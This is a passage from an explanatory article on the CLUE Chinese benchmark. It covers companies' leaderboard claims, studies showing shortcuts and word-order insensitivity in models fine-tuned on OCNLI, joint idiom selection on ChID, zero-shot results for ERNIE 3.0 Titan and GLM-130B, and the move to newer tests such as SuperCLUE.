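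Langboat used the ranking to support a different sales argument, that small, cheap models could compete with very large ones. In its report, the company emphasises that Mengzi beat a model with 200 billion parameters, and it offers four models small enough for ordinary business use. Four of the report's authors, including the first, did the work as interns.

Alibaba had publicised its models beating human scores before. *Alibaba AI Beats Humans in Reading-Comprehension Test*, on the company's news site Alizila, announced that an Alibaba model had passed the human score on an English test built by Microsoft. AliceMind later scored 81.26% on a test of questions about images, against 80.83% for people, as Jane Zhang reported in *Alibaba’s algorithm-powered machine outperforms humans in understanding visuals for the first time*.

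Quartz was still citing the score of 86.918 in September 2023, when Tencent opened a large language model to businesses, as evidence of the model's command of Chinese. This model was also called Hunyuan, but Quartz gave its size as 100 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of HunYuan-NLP 1T, so the score probably belonged to a different system. The article also attributed the human score to "human competitors", but it came from small groups of annotators who were not competing.

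Companies decided for themselves whether and when to enter, and had no reason to publicise a poor result. Ding and Xiao count CLUE among the most widely used Chinese-language benchmarks for large models, and say that developers tested Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 on it. Neither model appears among the leading entries listed for 2021 or November 2022. They may have scored lower, or their developers may never have entered the full ranking. The record therefore cannot establish which company had the best model. It is better evidence that, by November 2022, at least two teams could build a system that averaged almost 87% on these tests, through some combination of pre-training, extra data and tuning.

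The CLUE team then moved on to other work, including SuperCLUE, a newer series of tests for general-purpose models. By 2024, four of the five projects displayed at the top of the team's GitHub organisation page belonged to SuperCLUE.

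## What other tests say about the leaderboard scores

An average of 87% on nine tests could come from a good command of Chinese, patterns peculiar to the nine datasets, or both. Independent studies tested public models, especially RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, the best of the 2020 baselines, and did not cover Hunyuan, AliceMind or Mengzi's leaderboard entry. Their results are therefore better evidence of what the tasks require than of what the 2022 entries could do.

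### Sentence pairs written by linguists

Besides the nine tasks, CLUE has a diagnostic set of 514 sentence pairs that do not count towards the average. Linguists wrote them to cover nine phenomena, including negation, comparison and the timing of events. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on OCNLI, the inference task, which has the same question format, and tested them on these pairs. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large did best with 61.5%, about 17 points below its OCNLI score, and the other two scored under 55%.

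In one pair, the first sentence says that Ma Li and her mother Li Qin live here together, and the second says that Ma Li is Li Qin's mother. The sentences contradict each other, but all three models answered "entailment". Nearly every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so the models may have matched words without accounting for who was whose mother. Another pair is "Xiaohong is sad" and "Xiaohong is ugly". The Chinese words for "sad" (难过) and "ugly" (难看) begin with the same character, and two of the three models answered "entailment".

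RoBERTa's scores ranged from 74% on the timing of events to 43% on monotonicity, or whether a statement stays true when a broader or narrower word replaces one of its words. For example, if some students like to sing in the bathhouse, it does not follow that some female students do. These two categories have only 50 to 60 pairs each, so their scores have a standard error of about six points, and smaller differences between categories mean little. The team published no human score for the diagnostic set.

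### Shortcuts in OCNLI

A program should not be able to answer an inference question without reading the first sentence. To test this when they built OCNLI, Hu and colleagues replaced every first sentence with the same meaningless string in both training and testing. RoBERTa still chose the gold label 65.0% of the time, compared with 78.2% when it had both sentences. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 38.1%, so RoBERTa achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over that baseline with the second sentence alone.

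The clues came from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. The word for "any" appeared 472 times, 439 of them in contradictions, and 225 of 254 uses of "at least" were in entailments. The researchers had tried to prevent this in part of the dataset by letting writers use a negating word in at most one of every three contradictions, but the writers used "only" instead, which became a new clue.

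This experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees both sentences doesn't have to use it. In *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested whether models rely on shortcuts by using pairs on which a shortcut fails. When the second sentence of an OCNLI pair only reuses words from the first, the answer is "entailment" 79.5% of the time. The researchers generated 1,941 pairs with this kind of overlap, many of which are not entailments, such as "We left the bank clerk in the cinema" and "The bank clerk left us in the cinema".

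| Model and training data | OCNLI development set | Overlapping pairs that are entailments | Overlapping pairs that are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, OCNLI | 79.1 | 99.7 | 60.9 |
| XLM-R, OCNLI | 79.2 | 99.9 | 47.1 |
| XLM-R, OCNLI and English data | 82.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |

XLM-R, a model pre-trained on many languages, matched RoBERTa on OCNLI but scored 14 points lower on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Adding 1.3 million English sentence pairs to its training raised its score by only three points on OCNLI but by more than 23 on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Models with similar OCNLI scores can therefore differ greatly in how they reach their answers. People scored 98% on a small sample of the overlapping pairs.

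Irrelevant text also caused errors. When the researchers added a remark such as "and true is not false" to the second sentence, RoBERTa scored about 52%, while people scored 83%. When they added similar remarks to the first sentence, RoBERTa scored about 73%.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to replacing ordinary benchmarks with tests designed to make current models fail. They argue that such tests guarantee low scores, which reveal little about the ability in question. This objection partly applies to the bank-clerk pairs, which show that RoBERTa has a weakness but not how often it would matter in ordinary Chinese text.

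### Shuffling the words

Another way to find out what a task requires is to shuffle the words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this in *Out of Order* with English models fine-tuned on GLUE. They selected items that a model had answered correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of the six yes-or-no tasks, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed correct, where random guessing would give 50%. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%. One model judged two questions about marijuana and lung cancer to be duplicates, and still did so after the researchers scrambled one of them.

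In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on OCNLI and English data. They made 100 shuffled versions of each item, with no word in its original place. A RoBERTa model scored 78.4% on the normal Chinese sentences. For the items it got right, it still chose the correct label on 72.6% of the shuffled versions. Including the items it first got wrong, its accuracy on shuffled Chinese works out at about 64%, which is about 14 points lower than with normal word order and close to the 65% that RoBERTa scored without the first sentence.

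For 98.8% of the OCNLI items in the study, the model predicted the gold label on at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. Random guessing among the three possible labels would achieve this on practically every item.

People can often guess what a jumbled sentence meant, so a model that answers correctly on one does not prove that it ignores word order. Two experts who labelled shuffled English sentence pairs agreed with the gold label 58% and 38% of the time. Comparing them with RoBERTa is unfair to the experts, however, because Sinha and colleagues had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa got right.

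To correct this behaviour, the researchers trained an English model to be unsure about shuffled sentences. The share of items for which it accepted at least one shuffled version fell from 98% to 33%, while its accuracy on normal sentences barely changed, from 90.5% to 90.8%. The sentences came from MNLI, which the CLUE team had translated for its first inference task. Models that differ in their sensitivity to word order can therefore get almost the same score on this test.

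The result may not hold for all of CLUE. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that many language tasks outside GLUE require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn from fine-tuning. Word order probably matters little for sorting headlines and much more for answering questions about who did what in a C³ dialogue, but neither shuffling study included C³.

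### Choosing idioms together

Entrants could also gain points from the rules of a test, as in Su's method of filling ChID's blanks jointly so that no idiom repeats. In this invented example, the numbers are a model's scores for three idioms in two blanks:

| | Idiom A | Idiom B | Idiom C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Blank 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

If each blank is filled separately, both get idiom A, so at least one answer must be wrong. If the blanks are filled together, the best allowed combination is A for the first and B for the second, with a total score of 14. The other allowed combinations score 10 or less. If A and B are correct, filling the blanks together raises accuracy from one out of two to two out of two.

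With five blanks and ten idioms there are 30,240 legal combinations. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all. Choosing jointly can also make the answers worse. If the right answers in the example were B and A, separate choices would get one blank right and the joint choice would get none. Choosing jointly helps on average because the model's stronger preferences are more often correct.

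Joint selection added about 6% to accuracy, but Su's final scores were only 2.4 to 3.1 points above the CLUE team's for the same two models. The CLUE team may already have used a similar step, or Su's models may have been weaker than the CLUE team's before joint selection.

Joint selection is within the rules, and a student taking an exam would also cross off the idioms already used. But it adds nothing to the model's knowledge of idioms, and it wouldn't help a writer who needs one idiom for one sentence. It also complicates the comparison with people, because the students behind the human score probably had no shared list to cross off. A gain of 2.2 points on ChID raises the nine-task average by 0.24 points, which was Hunyuan's entire lead over the human score. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba disclosed whether its entry used the method, and a stronger model would gain less from it than Su's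 did because it makes fewer mistakes.

### Scores without task training

In a zero-shot test, a model answers without having trained on the task's labelled examples, so it cannot learn the habits of that dataset's annotators. Large models made such tests practical. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) describes a Baidu model with 260 billion parameters and reports both fine-tuned and zero-shot scores. In *GLM-130B* (2022), Zeng, Liu and colleagues compared the Baidu model with their own 130-billion-parameter bilingual model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI.

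The table adds the fine-tuned RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large for reference. Its scores come from the 2020 test sets and the others from development sets.

| Task | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, zero-shot | GLM-130B, zero-shot | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C³ | 54.9 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 72.3 |
| OCNLI | 44.6 | 74.7 | Not given | 78.2 |
| CMRC 2018 | 16.6 | 55.7 | Not given | 76.6 |
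| AFQMC | 69.0 | 71.2 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| ChID | 86.2 | Not given | 92.6 | 85.4 |

GLM-130B led by an average of 24 points on seven datasets that Zeng and colleagues took from CLUE, and by 13 points on five from FewCLUE, a related benchmark for learning from few examples. Part of the lead probably comes from a difference in training. About 5% of GLM-130B's pre-training text was exercises with instructions, taken from 74 datasets. None were Chinese versions of the test tasks, but some were English inference and pronoun tasks, so the model had trained on the same kind of question in another language. The researchers also gave it the instructions for the Chinese tests in English.

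These zero-shot scores are not directly comparable with leaderboard scores. Leaderboard entrants fine-tuned their models on thousands of labelled examples for most tasks and on hundreds of thousands for ChID. They could combine several models, and they answered test questions whose correct answers were hidden. Zeng and colleagues tested one general model on public development sets. Zero-shot scores also depend on how researchers word the instructions and turn the model's output into an answer.

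Scores on IFLYTEK, the task of sorting apps into 119 categories, depend heavily on the set-up. ERNIE 3.0 Titan scored 79.8% zero-shot but 63.5% after fine-tuning, and training is unlikely to have made it 16 points worse. Its zero-shot score on the FewCLUE version of the task was 40.4%. The model probably had fewer categories to choose from in the test where it scored 79.8%.

Despite these differences, the zero-shot results are good evidence of real progress. Without training on C³, GLM-130B scored higher on it than the best model of 2020 did after training on it, and Zeng and colleagues found minimal overlap between GLM-130B's pre-training text and the CLUE data. In July 2021, Baidu's earlier model ERNIE 3.0 scored 44.3% zero-shot on OCNLI, not far above what a model would score by always choosing the most common label, and *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) acknowledged much room for improvement on inference.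 About 15 months later, GLM-130B scored 74.7% zero-shot on the same task.

Some of what XLM-R learned from English may have been shortcuts, since many answers in MNLI can also be guessed from the second sentence alone. But shortcuts cannot easily explain its score on the new questions about Chinese idioms in the 2021 study by Hu and colleagues. XLM-R scored 74.3% on these after fine-tuning on English pairs alone, while a Chinese RoBERTa fine-tuned on OCNLI scored 68.0%. The English examples contained no Chinese idioms, so XLM-R must have used what it learned in pre-training.

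Fine-tuning still raised ERNIE 3.0 Titan's C³ score by 33 points and its ChID score by six. Some of this gain comes from useful skill at the task and some from familiarity with the particular dataset, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

### From GLUE to broader tests

Models had passed the human scores on English benchmarks earlier. The SuperGLUE paper reports that a model had scored 88.4 on GLUE by early July 2019, against 87.1 for people. Pham and colleagues count 14 methods above the human score by late 2020. On SuperGLUE, models passed the human score of 89.8 in January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3. The English version of ERNIE 3.0 reached 90.6 that July. The margins over people were also small, at about one point on GLUE and half a point on SuperGLUE.

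Bowman and Dahl argued that benchmarks of this kind had stopped working because unreliable systems scored so high that there was little room to show that other systems were better. They asked for tests that measure the intended ability, have accurate labels, contain enough items to detect small improvements, and do not reward socially biased systems. By November 2022, CLUE fell short on at least the first three, because OCNLI contained shortcuts, TNEWS contained ambiguous headlines, and the gap between the top two entries was about the size of their sampling error.

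Models can really improve before their average score saturates, and a model that does well on an old test may do badly on a new one. GLM-130B scored 77.5% on C³ but only 44.8% on MMLU, an English test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

Chinese researchers began building broader tests before any model passed CLUE's human score. One was CUGE, released in December 2021. The CUGE paper argued that a benchmark for general language ability must be comprehensive and systematic. CUGE grouped 19 datasets under seven abilities, included writing as well as understanding, and reported results at several levels instead of relying on one average.

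In 2020, Xu and colleagues expected that CLUE would need new tasks or new forms of evaluation once models caught up with people. In May 2023 the group launched SuperCLUE, which includes multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and users' ratings of the answers. Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chat models, but they have no single correct answer, so the score depends on who or what judges the response.
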